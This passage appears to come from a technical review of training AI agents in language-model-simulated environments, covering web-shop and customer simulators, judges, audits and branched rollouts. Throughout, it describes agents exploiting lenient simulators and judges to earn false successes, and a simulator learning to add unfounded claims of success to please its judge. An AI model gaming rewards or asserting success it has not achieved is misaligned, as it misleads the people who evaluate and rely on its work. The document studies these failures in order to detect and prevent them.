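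The gap between the simulated and real success rates grows from 0 to 85 points in the checkout example, but it shrank from 49 to 35 points in Hashmi and colleagues' study.

But the simulator-only share can fall because the agent gets better and fails less often. A stricter test is how often the simulator attempt passed when the matching browser attempt failed. From the table, this rate was 70% for the untrained agent, then 69%, 63% and 66% after the three rounds. It should have risen if the agent had been learning to earn false successes, but it stayed roughly level. The comparison is imperfect because the two attempts in a pair are separate runs, so in some pairs the agent will have done the task properly in the simulator and made a mistake in the browser.

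The training method helps explain why leniency did not turn into exploitation. Training only compares attempts at the same task, so an error that helps every attempt equally has no effect. In the 446.04 task, for example, the judge passed all six wrong totals. In the first update phase that Hashmi and colleagues recorded, every attempt got the same verdict in 178 of 300 groups. An error becomes dangerous when it helps only some attempts, as the skipped address does. In the 21,042 task, if the judge failed some of the other attempts, training would have reinforced the wrong sums.

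Leniency still hinders learning, because the agent gets no training signal to improve on a task it already appears to solve. The final agent never achieved a strict success on 67 of the 150 test tasks. On 29 of those, the judge passed all three of the agent's simulator attempts, so the agent would have learned nothing from them if they had been training tasks.

The overall simulator-only share can also fall while the agent is learning to exploit one particular error. In the tasks with the cheapest item, every simulated success was simulator-only, because no attempt passed in the browser. If the simulated pass rate in that group had climbed from 40% to 58% during training, that would have been a sign of exploitation, even with a falling overall share. Developers should therefore track the simulator-only share separately for each type of task and, if possible, for each known error. The agent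 used the invalid "press_enter" command less often after training, which is reassuring.

After the three rounds, Hashmi and colleagues trained the agent to resist malicious instructions planted in web pages. Its final judged success rate under attack was 57.5%, compared with 48.1% for the untrained agent. They did not run these later agents in a browser, so it is unknown how much of that gain is real.

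### How an agent exploited a simulated customer

Learned exploitation did appear in *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which trained customer-service agents to talk to a customer and change records in a database, for example to process a return. A language model played the customer, working from a description of what the customer wanted. The rest of the environment was ordinary software. The database rejected any change that broke the company's rules. At the end, a program compared the database with the correct final version, and the attempt succeeded only if every row matched, apart from details such as timestamps.

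The customer was therefore the only part that a language model simulated. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users tend to agree with an agent's mistakes, and that training can exploit this. With a database check, the agent gains nothing when the customer accepts the wrong jacket, because the wrong jacket is still in the order. But the agent can still gain by getting extra information from the customer. Zeng and colleagues suggest that it may learn to phrase its questions in ways that draw hints or favourable replies from the particular model playing the customer. For instance, a real customer might not remember an order number, while a simulated one might recite it from its instructions when asked in the right way.

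To test for this, they trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. They set the customer's temperature to 0.1 for one copy, which made its replies nearly predictable, and to 1.0 for the other. They then tested both agents on τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, once with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer and once with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which neither agent had trained with.

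The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards and reached them sooner. Its benchmark score stayed high throughout training when DeepSeek played the customer, but rose and then fell when GPT-4.1 did. On the retail tasks, its score with GPT-4.1 peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply. The agent trained with the varied customer earned lower rewards, but its score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually passed the other agent's.

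After step 700, the score fell only with the unfamiliar customer, which supports the diagnosis that the agent had become specialised in the customer it trained with. If the training algorithm had broken down, the score would have fallen with both. The fall matters more than the lower score, because an agent that transfers imperfectly might just need more practice, but this one lost an ability it had shown a few hundred steps earlier. As in the checkout example, neither the training reward nor an early test would have revealed the problem.

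The evidence for the cause is weaker. The scores show that the agent's behaviour suited one model better than another, but not which behaviour was responsible. The agent may have been extracting hints, as Zeng and colleagues suggest, or it may have stopped handling replies that DeepSeek never gives at low temperature. The curves would look the same either way. The researchers also tested only two temperatures and one unfamiliar customer, which was another language model.

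Timing may also explain why Hashmi and colleagues saw no exploitation. In the one round of training they describe in detail, their web agent received 150 updates, each based on 12 attempts. In Zeng and colleagues' main training setup, each step used 8 attempts at each of 64 tasks. The settings are too different for an exact comparison, but the web agent clearly had much less training in which to discover its simulator's weaknesses.

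### Does a more varied customer solve the problem?

Zeng and colleagues recommend making the simulated customer more diverse, and they used a temperature of 1.0 for their main agents. The best agent completed 79.5% of the benchmark's tasks, up from 40.7% for the model they started with. But they measured that score with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, as in training, and in the temperature experiment this was the test that showed no decline. The gain is too large to be mostly exploitation, but the 79.5% may be too high. A score with a different model as the customer would be more informative.

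More randomness helped, as it did in the learned Doom game, but Zeng and colleagues didn't test enough settings to find where it stops helping. Temperature is also a limited tool because it varies one model's output without changing its underlying tendencies. Zeng and colleagues propose using several different models as customers, giving them different personalities, and having them interrupt or behave imperfectly.

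Another approach is to train a better simulated user. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model trained to imitate users, using human conversations and 13 patterns of realistic behaviour. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 across eight environments and with all nine of the models that played the user in testing, none of which had been used in training. Testing with nine unfamiliar users is much stronger than testing with one, and it addresses a weakness in the temperature experiment, where a quirk of GPT-4.1 could have influenced the result.

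All nine are still language models, and models may share habits that people don't have. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of text-based simulators, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers usually check simulated users against other simulated users or model judges, so an apparent improvement may mean only that two models agree. They cite a study in which GPT-4o had been too cooperative as a simulated user, and agents' success dropped sharply when a model trained on real conversations replaced it. A test with an unfamiliar model can therefore reveal exploitation, as it did for Zeng and colleagues, but a good result doesn't prove that the agent will work with people.

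It's also uncertain whether the remedy carries over to simulated web pages. A customer can ask for a refund in many ways, nearly all of them realistic, so more variety gives the agent useful practice. But clicking an order button has only one correct result for a given state of the shop, so it would be safer to keep a page simulator's rules fixed and vary only what differs between real sites, such as layout and product names.

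### When practice in a simulator beats practice in the real environment

Simulator errors don't always make training worse. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) compared training in real software with training in a simulator. They used OfficeBench, a benchmark of office work with documents, spreadsheets, calendars and email. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from synthetic examples, and trained two versions of it with 64 steps of reinforcement learning on tasks that use one application. One version practised in the real OfficeBench software. The other was trained with their Simia-RL method, in which OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the response to every action and decided whether the task was complete. They tested both on OfficeBench tasks that use two or three applications.

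| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| After practice in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| After practice in the simulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the feedback. When an action fails, the real software returns a short, fixed error message, while the simulator returns a description of what went wrong. In their example, the agent tries to schedule something that overlaps with a lunch break, the simulator's response identifies the conflict, and the agent changes its plan and completes the task. More attempts then succeed, which gives training more successes to reinforce.

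The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* suggests instead that the same result arose because simulated responses are more consistent and easier to explore than those of a noisy real environment. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the simulator differed from the real software in both respects, and also in who awarded the reward. Training in the real software, with its error messages rewritten to be as helpful as the simulator's, would test the explanation that Li and colleagues prefer.

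The result is also fragile. Most of the published scores are consistent with a test set of 51 two-application tasks and 55 three-application tasks. If those are the sizes, the simulator's advantage is about two tasks in one set and three in the other. Li and colleagues made this comparison with a single model and give no error bars. The scores do support the conclusion that, for a short training run, practice in a simulator was roughly as good as practice in the real environment.

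This seems to conflict with the study of simulated customers, in which extra help from the simulator was the suspected cause of the trouble. The effect of the help depends on what the agent learns from it. If it learns that meetings shouldn't overlap with lunch, and the real calendar applies the same rule, the lesson still works when the explanations stop. If it learns to make a careless booking and wait for the simulator to explain the problem, it will do worse with software that only reports an error. The simulator could also explain a rule that the real software doesn't have. A developer can check for dependence on help by continuing to train with the simulator's messages shortened to match the real ones. If the simulated success rate collapses, the agent was relying on the longer messages.

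In a second comparison, training with a simulator worked better because the simulator was deliberately harder than reality. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to collect information from the web, once with a live search engine and once with a simulated one. The simulated engine searched an invented world, so the agent couldn't answer from memory. The engine was also instructed to return results that hinted at an answer without giving it away. On WideSearch, a benchmark in which agents fill in tables with facts from the real web, the model scored 34.0% before training, 45.6% after training with live search and 50.3% after training with simulated search.

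The agent trained in the simulator also went from opening about 2.5 pages per task to about 4, while the agent trained with the live engine went down to about 1.5, because real search results often contained enough to answer. Opening more pages suits a benchmark that rewards complete tables. The simulator differed from real search engines in ways that made success harder, so the differences gave the agent no shortcuts.

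*Qwen-AgentWorld* also shows how little training in an unguided simulator may achieve. Training a tool-using agent in a simulator with no special instructions changed its score from 32.4% to 31.5% on the Tool Decathlon benchmark and from 21.5% to 24.6% on MCPMark. The scores rose to 36.1% and 33.8% when the simulator was given a description of the hidden state behind each task, such as the database contents and the user's permissions, along with instructions about which errors to introduce. A simulator given the database contents can reject an impossible request that it might otherwise let through.

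The researchers concluded that tests in real environments ruled out exploitation of the simulator. Those tests do show that some of the agents' gains were real. But an agent can learn useful skills and simulator-only tricks at the same time, as in the earlier example of the shoe size and the address, and the real score reflects only the net effect. Training in the unguided simulator, for example, did not improve the Tool Decathlon score. The researchers' explanation is that the feedback was too noisy to teach anything, but the agent may instead have learned tricks that didn't transfer. The simulated success rate before and after training would help to tell these apart. If it rose while the real score stayed flat, exploitation would be the more likely explanation.

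## Testing the simulator before training in it

A developer can find many errors that favour the agent before training starts by giving the simulator actions whose real outcomes are on record and comparing its predictions with those outcomes. The usual accuracy figure won't reveal these errors, because it counts errors an agent can exploit together with errors that only slow it down.

### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

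Control researchers encountered this problem with much simpler models. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. For each model, they measured the probability it gave to recorded movements and the reward a planner earned when using the model to choose actions.

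Better prediction did not always mean better control. With recordings from an expert controller, the correlation between the two was 0.59 for the cart and 0.07 for the robot. With recordings spread over the whole range of possible situations, it was −0.06 for the cart and 0.19 for the robot.

The researchers then searched for changes to one cart model that would lower the reward without worsening the model's predictions. They adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the prediction score improved slightly. Because the search was deliberate, this result proves only that such models exist. The weak correlations, however, came from ordinary training.

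Training makes the model good at predicting recorded steps, but the developer needs a model that leads to good actions. Lambert and colleagues called this problem objective mismatch. Their remedy was to give more weight to steps near a known good solution. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the solution in advance. The reward also dropped if the data lay too close to that solution, because the model then handled small deviations poorly.

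*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) sorts 46 papers on proposed remedies into four groups. The largest group trains models to get the value of each situation right, even if other details are wrong. For a simulated shop, that means accepting and refusing the same orders as the real shop.

The gap between prediction accuracy and task performance also appears with language models. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), researchers trained agents to predict what their environment would show next. In a text-based game of household tasks, they replaced the correct observations in the training data with mismatched ones. Prediction accuracy fell by 29.8%, but the share of tasks solved on the first attempt fell by only 2.75 percentage points. This evidence is indirect because the models were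 learning to act, not serving as simulators. For learned video simulators in robotics, *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a benchmark in which visual quality correlated only weakly to moderately with usefulness.

A simulator's average quality still matters somewhat. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports training the same agent in two simulators of a general-purpose computer assistant's work. On the paper's benchmark of simulation quality, its specialised simulator scored 58.7 and the general model Qwen3.6-Plus scored 50.8. Training in the specialised simulator raised the agent's scores on two outside benchmarks by 4.3 and 7.1 points, while training in the other changed them by 1.3 and −0.1. Two simulators are too few to show how closely an agent's gains follow simulator quality, but an agent is unlikely to learn much from a very poor simulator.

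### Collecting and replaying real transitions

An audit starts with transitions recorded on the real site or a working copy of it. Each record contains the session so far, the agent's action and the page that followed. The records must include failed actions, which cleaning filters like WebWorld's tend to remove, and they should come from several agents, including weak ones.

The developer then gives the simulator the real session and the recorded action, and compares the page it writes with the real one. Using the real session at every step keeps an early mistake from affecting later comparisons. To test for errors that build up over a whole rollout, the developer separately lets the agent act in the simulator and then repeats its actions on the real site.

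Word-for-word comparison is too strict for web pages, and automatic similarity scores are too lenient. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that these scores can stay high when the predicted outcome is wrong. The benchmark in *Qwen-AgentWorld* sensibly requires an exact match only for content that follows strictly from earlier steps. Background details need only be plausible, and values such as timestamps need only have the right format. For the shoe shop, the basket, the total and whether the order was accepted must match exactly, but the order number can be any valid one.

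The next step is to sort the mismatches by whether they favour the agent. Favourable errors include confirming an invalid order, dropping an error message and filling in a field the agent left blank. Rejecting a valid order is unfavourable. Many mismatches, such as a different list of recommended shoes, are neither.

Errors that favour the agent need a separate measure, the share of actions refused by the real environment that the simulator accepts. Dividing by all transitions would hide these errors, as average accuracy does.

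### Searching for favourable errors on purpose

Recorded sessions contain few bad actions, so the developer has to create some and run each one both in the simulator and on the real site or a copy of it.

| Test action | Typical real response | Favourable error |
|---|---|---|
| Submit an order with a required field empty | The form returns with an error message | An order confirmation |
| Use an invalid command, or click a button that doesn't exist | The browser reports an error and the page stays the same | The page changes as if the command had worked |
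| Skip the payment step and open the confirmation page | The shop returns the customer to the basket | A completed order |
| Type "payment received" into the comment box | The shop stores the comment and nothing else changes | A later page that lists the order as paid |

A good way to find more tests is to list every condition an action depends on and then break each one in turn. For a shoe order, the conditions would include a chosen size, an item in stock, an address and a valid payment. In *TESS* (2026), a language model wrote the rules of a simulated household as program code. The researchers read the rules and found them mostly accurate, but some conditions were missing. An agent with both hands full could still handle other objects, a running dishwasher could be opened, and appliances worked without being plugged in.

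A program can check many of the simulator's replies. *Qwen-AgentWorld* includes tests such as deleting a file that doesn't exist and writing to a protected location, and a program looks for an error signal in the reply. Each test needs many repetitions with varied wording. If a simulator refuses all of 100 independent invalid orders, its true rate of false acceptance could still be as high as about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 refusals in a row.

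Simulators trained on a judge's scores are especially suspect. During reinforcement learning, the *Qwen-AgentWorld* simulator began adding claims to its output that an operation had succeeded and every field was correct, because the judge scored such text more highly. The researchers responded by basing a tenth of the reward on program checks and grading fixed content by exact match. If a simulator kept doing this, it would give agents unfounded confirmations of success, which the judge scoring the agents would treat as evidence.

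### Testing the judge on known failures

The judge also needs testing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how often a judge accepts incorrect work, which an overall agreement rate doesn't show. Hashmi and colleagues' judge passed 7.5% to 10.4% of the browser attempts that failed their strict check.

The developer can easily make failed attempts by taking a successful one and changing the shoe size or deleting the step that submits the form. A program that inspects the final state of the real software can also label attempts, and it's usually more reliable than a language model. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a checking program agreed with human annotators on 113 of 120 computer tasks, while a language-model judge agreed with them on 95.

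Unsupported claims of success are an important test for judges too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that judges treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent finished the task. A developer can measure this by grading each failed attempt twice, once as recorded and once with a confident closing message added, and attributing any rise in the pass rate to the message.

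Human labels also contain errors. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 attempts that annotators had labelled successful and judged 8 to be failures. In one, the task was to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose a screenshot from a phone.

Finally, the developer should test the simulator and judge together by running the invalid actions in the simulator, having the judge grade the results, and measuring what fraction pass. This is the rate at which the training setup will reward those actions.

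### A more accurate simulator that is easier to exploit

Suppose a developer has 10,000 recorded steps from the shoe shop. In 9,900 of them the shop carried out the action. In the other 100 the agent submitted an order without an address, and the shop refused it. The developer replays all of them in two simulators, with these invented results:

| | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 9,900 ordinary steps | 99 | 495 |
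| Invalid orders accepted, out of 100 | 90 | 2 |
| Average accuracy | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| Simulated success of the careful policy | 74% | 53% |
| Simulated success of the hurried policy | 87% | 2% |

If any error on an ordinary step ruins the attempt, the careful policy, which needs eight ordinary steps and would succeed 80% of the time in the real shop, does worse in simulator A. There, all eight steps go right with probability 0.99⁸, or 92%, so the policy succeeds in 74% of attempts. The hurried policy takes three ordinary steps and submits the order without an address. It succeeds in simulator A with probability 0.99³ × 0.90, or 87%, but always fails in the real shop because this time no customer has a saved address.

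Simulator A has the higher average accuracy, but training in it would favour the policy that never works. Simulator B understates the careful policy by 27 points and would slow learning, but it ranks the two policies correctly by a wide margin.

A small error rate can matter more when an agent repeats a refused action. With a limit of 12 actions, the hurried policy can submit its invalid order up to nine times. If each submission in simulator B had an independent 2% chance of being accepted, at least one of the nine would be accepted 17% of the time. An audit should therefore include agents that repeat refused actions.

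### Which transitions language models get wrong

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as simulators against software that gives a definite right answer. The software consisted of 167 small programs that agents operate through tool calls, such as a fund manager's records or a booking calendar. The researchers had an agent use the programs, recorded the data before and after each call along with the program's reply, and chose 400 of these recorded transitions.

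Each model received the program's current data, the call and the code that handles the call. The model had to predict the reply and list every change to the data. Liu and colleagues scored the reply and the changes separately and required an exact match for each.

Seven leading models got 99% or 100% of the resulting data correct when the call changed nothing, but when it changed something, they got the data right in only 10% to 23% of cases. They were right 36% to 72% of the time with one change and at most 4% of the time with five. Long series of identical changes, such as blocking ten consecutive dates, were easier. Letting the models reason before answering barely helped, with scores of 19% to 25% on calls that changed something.

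When they got the data wrong in cases with three or more changes, four of the models still wrote exactly the right reply 50% to 64% of the time. An agent in that simulator would see a normal confirmation and discover the mistake later, if at all. An audit of a web simulator should therefore follow each important action with a step that reveals its effects, such as opening the basket or the order history.

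The errors fell into several types:

- **Missing side effects.** The models often updated the main record but forgot to create a related one, such as a log entry. Where three or more changes were needed and the data came out wrong, they left out newly added records in 68% to 79% of the cases that had any. In a shop, a simulator that forgets to reduce the stock would let an agent buy the last pair of shoes twice.
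- **Values set while the program runs.** Timestamps and generated identifiers can't be predicted from the code. They appeared in about a quarter of the failures with three or more changes, so exact matching makes the models look somewhat worse than they are.
- **Invented refusals.** Four models rejected three valid wildlife observations. One of them called the observations duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart.
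- **Invented results.** Asked to analyse one company's shares, a model reported on two and made up the data for the second.

*EnvSimBench* provides little evidence about the errors that matter most for exploitation, because only 20 of its 400 cases are calls that the program refused. All seven models correctly left the data unchanged in all 20, but with so few cases, a model could still wrongly make a change on up to 14% of refused calls. The models also tended to predict no changes when many were needed, which would give the right answer on refused calls even if they hadn't recognized the refusal. One model replied that a workout had been scheduled when the program had refused the request.

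Liu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model only on calls that changed the data. It got the data right in 47.5% of all cases, the best overall result in the study, compared with 45.3% for the version they recommend. But when a call failed or changed nothing, it never gave the right reply and wrote a success message instead. This is the same problem as in the invented example of simulators A and B, but in real software, and it shows why deleting failed actions from a simulator's training data is dangerous.

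The models in *EnvSimBench* also had the advantage of seeing the program's code and full data, which a web simulator must infer from earlier pages.

### How far the policy can stray from the training data

An audit based on one agent's recordings may not hold for another agent. *From Word to World* tested this with simulators trained on GPT-4o's sessions in four text environments, including WebShop, a simplified online shop. Several other agents carried out tasks in the simulators, and the researchers repeated the agents' actions in the real environments. Their consistency ratio is the success rate of the repeated actions divided by the same agent's success rate when acting directly in the real environment. A ratio of 1 means plans made in the simulator work as well as plans made in reality.

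With a simulator built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the ratio averaged 0.91 to 0.96 in the three more structured environments and 0.67 in WebShop, where the simulator had trouble generating realistic search results. Starting GPT-4o's sessions with real search results raised its WebShop ratio from 0.56 to nearly 1. The ratio was lower for weaker agents. GPT-4o-mini's was 0.70 in SciWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, and 0.16 in WebShop. The researchers attribute this to weaker agents taking actions unrelated to the goal and so reaching situations that GPT-4o's sessions never covered.

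They then trained two simulators of SciWorld on 4,000 sessions each, one using sessions from GPT-4o alone and the other using sessions from four different agents. For GPT-4o-mini, which was not one of those four, the ratio was 0.49 with the first simulator and 0.81 with the second. The scores suggest that the test had 195 tasks, in which case this is a difference of only 8 tasks. Across the four agents that had supplied no data, the average ratio was 0.83 with the first simulator and 0.91 with the second, though for Gemini 2.5 Flash it fell from 0.92 to 0.82.

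The ratio also leaves out the success rate in the simulator itself, which is important for exploitation. For those four agents, the success rate in the simulator trained only on GPT-4o was 25.9%, and the same actions succeeded 33.3% of the time when repeated in the real environment. For the simulator trained on varied sessions, the rates were 43.5% and 33.7%. Varied data thus changed the simulator from about 7 points too strict to about 10 points too lenient, and the plans made in it worked no better on average. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* notes that such ratios are increasingly replacing exact-match accuracy. A developer who uses them should report the simulated success rate beside the real one.

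None of this shows how far from the training data an agent can safely go. The agents in *From Word to World* differed because they were different models, and none had trained in the simulator. Training could lead a policy to simulator errors that a fixed agent rarely encounters, so the developer has to repeat the audit as the policy changes.

### Giving the simulator instructions

Developers can also prevent favourable errors by writing the conditions of the simulated environment into the simulator's prompt, which *Qwen-AgentWorld* calls controllable simulation. For the tool-using tasks described earlier, the prompts also specify what the simulator should withhold and what final state counts as success.

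For the search tasks, the researchers built 1,000 fictional worlds, each with a database of 300 to 500 rows, and computed the correct answers by querying these databases. The simulator then invented search results and web pages that fitted the data. It had instructions to keep the full answer out of the short summaries and to mix useful results with irrelevant ones.

In the results given earlier, instructed simulation beat uninstructed simulation on tool-using tasks and beat live search on search tasks. But the researchers didn't train a search agent in an uninstructed simulator or a tool-using agent in the real software, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from the instructions and how much from simulation. The comparison with live search covers only the first 60 training steps. The gain was also smaller for a stronger model, whose WideSearch score rose from 70.1% to 74.0%.

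The instructions prevent some shortcuts, such as answering from memory or stopping after reading summaries that hide the answer. But in the search tasks, the simulator's prompt includes the answer, so an agent might learn to write queries that make the simulator reveal it. The evidence that the simulator does not reveal it is mainly examples of its written reasoning, in which it identifies a query as unrelated to the answer and leaves the answer out.

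The larger *Qwen-AgentWorld* model's results on automatic checks are less reassuring. On search tasks, these checks test whether a simulator follows its instructions and stays consistent with earlier results. The model passed 59.0% of them, compared with 63.5% for the general model it was built from. The special training improved the simulator on most other kinds of task, but instructions can't reliably close a shortcut if the simulator often ignores them.

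To test for leaks, a developer can send the simulator queries that ask for the answer outright or repeat the task word for word, and count how many summaries contain the answer. Sending the same queries to a simulator without the answer in its prompt shows how often it would appear by chance. The developer can also watch how the agent's behaviour changes during training. An agent that had found a leak would open fewer pages as training went on, whereas the agent in *Qwen-AgentWorld* opened more.

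## Limiting rollout length and mixing in real data

Simulator errors accumulate less if each rollout starts from a real situation and stops after a few steps. Developers can also train on real experience as well as simulated experience, so that part of the reward comes from real outcomes. Both methods are older than language models, and *DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied them to web agents. Both methods make exploitation harder, but an agent can still reach any error within a step or two of its starting page.

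### Branched rollouts

Janner and colleagues combined short rollouts with real starting points in their 2019 method, Model-Based Policy Optimization. The agent acts in the real environment, and the algorithm stores every step and refits the environment model to the growing collection. It then picks stored states at random and runs the current policy inside the model for k steps from each one. The simulated steps become training data. They call this a branched rollout.

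Many earlier methods started every simulated rollout at the beginning of the task, so the model had to stay accurate for the whole task. Researchers often shortened their test tasks to make this possible. Branching starts rollouts from states reached in real runs, so one real run of a thousand steps supplies a thousand starting points for rollouts of one or five steps.

Stopping a rollout after k steps would leave out any later reward, so Model-Based Policy Optimization uses a value function, a separate network that learns to estimate the total future reward from a given state.

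The best k depends on two errors. Let ε_π be the distance between the current policy's action probabilities and those of the policy that gathered the data, and let ε_m be the model's average error per step under the current policy. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an effective horizon h, the bound that Janner and colleagues derive simplifies to

J ≥ J_branch − 2[h²γᵏε_π + hkε_m]

Here J is the policy's real value and J_branch is its value in branched rollouts. The first term in the brackets shrinks as k grows, because longer rollouts reflect more of the current policy's behaviour and less of the old policy's. The second term grows with k because every simulated step adds error.

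With a discount of 0.9 and a policy distance of 0.1, the bound is tightest at 16 simulated steps for a model error of 0.02, and at 7 for an error of 0.05. At an error of 0.1, simulated steps no longer tighten it. The bound indicates only the direction of the tradeoff, because in all three cases it allows a shortfall larger than the highest possible return. An earlier version, which assumed the worst about how the model handles new behaviour, was tightest with no simulated steps (k = 0). Janner and colleagues justified using the model only after measuring how slowly its error grew in practice.

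### What the robot experiments showed

On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, Model-Based Policy Optimization needed 300,000 real steps to match the performance a leading model-free method reached after 3 million. On the one-legged Hopper, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than short ones, even though the model was still fairly accurate at that length. At 500 steps, the model was too inaccurate for the agent to learn effectively.

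Janner and colleagues also checked for exploitation by running the trained Hopper policy in both the model and the real environment. The two returns agreed closely, and on the other tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but the result can't be attributed to short rollouts alone, because the method also used an ensemble of models and kept refitting them to the agent's latest real behaviour. A frozen web simulator isn't refitted in this way.

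Fröhlich, Zeilinger and colleagues (2021) got less reassuring results from a slightly modified version in *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning*. This version did well on four tasks in one physics engine but learned almost nothing on the same tasks in another, where starting positions varied more. They also compared rollouts of 1, 5 and 10 steps on a running robot while holding the total amount of simulated data fixed. One-step rollouts gave too little variety, contrary to what Janner and colleagues had found.

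One method uses real data to correct the model's predictions. Suppose a robot's foot moved to 12.0 cm in a recorded step. The model predicts 11.5 cm for the recorded action and 11.8 cm for the action the new policy would take. The corrected prediction is 12.0 + (11.8 − 11.5) = 12.3 cm, so the model supplies only the difference that the new action makes. If the policy repeats the recorded actions, the prediction equals the recording and no error accumulates.

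Fröhlich and colleagues show that a gain measured in the model can be misleading because the model's estimate of either the old policy's performance or the new policy's may be wrong. Their correction deals with errors about the old policy, but exploitation comes from errors about the new one, because training moves the policy toward actions that don't appear in the recordings. If the careful policy made all the shoe shop recordings, none of them contains an order without an address, so there is no real outcome to correct the model's false confirmation.

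A developer can apply the same idea to web pages, even though pages can't be added and subtracted like positions. The training software can return the recorded page when the agent takes the recorded action, and call the simulator only when the agent takes a different action.

### What a short limit leaves open

Suppose a rollout starts from a recorded page where the customer has chosen the shoes and opened the checkout form but has not yet entered an address. One click on the order button brings up the false confirmation, so even a limit of one step allows the exploit. Branching may make the exploit more common, because it can start the agent one click away from the false confirmation.

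Short rollouts protect best against errors that are unlikely at any single step but can occur at many steps. If each step has a 1% chance of a serious error, cutting rollouts from 12 steps to 5 lowers the chance of at least one such error from 11% to 5%. But if the simulator nearly always accepts an empty address, the error happens almost every time the agent clicks the button, however short the rollout.

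Even a one-step rollout can mislead the agent if the value function is wrong about the state where the rollout stops. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, point out that a model can produce a state that never occurs in reality. The estimated value of such a state may be arbitrary because no real experience corrects it, and the error spreads when the algorithm adjusts its estimate for a real state toward that value. They avoided this by running the model backwards from real states, so that every update relied on the value of a state the agent had actually visited. In a test environment they designed to study the problem, this method worked with an imperfect model, while three forms of the usual approach failed. They found the same pattern on three standard tasks.

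Short rollouts can cause problems even when the model is perfect. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied methods that learn from a fixed set of recorded data and short simulated rollouts. When they replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and kept everything else the same, the methods failed completely on most tasks, although performance should have improved.

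The cause was states that the agent could reach only on the last step of a rollout. The agent never acted from those states, so nothing corrected their estimated values, and the policy moved toward the states with the most overestimated values. The estimates would have made sense only if rewards were around 100 million, but the real rewards stayed below 10.

Ding and colleagues don't use a value function, so their method can't fail in the same way. But a success verdict on an unfinished rollout has a similar weakness, because if the grader passes a half-completed order, no later step will reveal the mistake.

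### How *DynaWeb* trains a web agent

Ding and colleagues started with NNetNav, an 8-billion-parameter agent already trained to imitate recorded browsing sessions. For the simulator, they fine-tuned GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on recordings from the same project.

Most actions change only a small part of a page, so a simulator trained to write whole pages learns mainly to copy. Ding and colleagues therefore had GPT-oss-120b describe in words what each recorded action changed, and trained the simulator to predict that description. During a rollout, the simulator first predicts the change and then rewrites the current page to include it.

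Two features of this simulator could give agents errors to exploit. It receives only the current page, the action and the task, whereas WebWorld receives the whole session. If the page doesn't show what is in the basket, the simulator has to guess. Ding and colleagues also removed recordings with invalid actions or inconsistent transitions, so their training data, like WebWorld's, may contain few refusals.

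Each rollout starts from a random page in the recorded sessions, which can be from any stage of a task. It lasts at most five steps and ends earlier if the simulator writes a final page. The agent then receives a reward of 1 or 0 from what the paper calls "model-based self-assessment", and the introduction describes the simulator as the source of this feedback. If the same model writes the pages and grades the result, it may well reward false confirmations that it wrote itself.

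Ding and colleagues then replaced a random half of the simulated rollouts with expert sessions from the recordings. Training again compares the rollouts in a group and treats each rollout as a unit, so a false success reinforces every step that led to it.

They tested the agents on WebArena and on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Agent | WebArena | WebVoyager |
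|---|---|---|
| NNetNav, the starting agent | 15.8 | 28.9 |
| WebRL, the best competing method | 26.7 | 32.6 |
| *DynaWeb* | 31.0 | 38.7 |
| *DynaWeb* method with an untrained simulator | 20.9 | 28.6 |

Both tests used working websites rather than the simulator, so the gains are real. The lead over WebRL on WebArena is about 35 of the benchmark's 812 tasks. The WebVoyager score is less certain because the paper reports 38.7% in its main comparison but 35.4% when it compares the trained simulator with the untrained one, and it does not explain the difference.

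Ding and colleagues also varied the settings one at a time and found that success peaked with rollouts of four to five steps. Agents trained only on simulated rollouts tended to do worse than a baseline agent trained only to imitate recordings. Agents trained on a mix with about 40% real sessions did much better than that baseline, and adding more real data brought little further gain.

*DynaWeb* reports only one round of simulator training, before reinforcement learning began, so the real sessions could correct the agent but not the simulator. In the survey of text-based simulators, Li and colleagues instead describe *DynaWeb* as updating the simulator and the agent together.

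### How often the simulator was wrong

Ding and colleagues checked their simulator on recorded steps. When an action changed only part of a page, the predicted change matched the recorded description 97% of the time. For actions that led to a whole new page, about 36% of the data, a GPT-5 judge scored the predictions 3.4 out of 4 on average and rated about 12% of them completely wrong.

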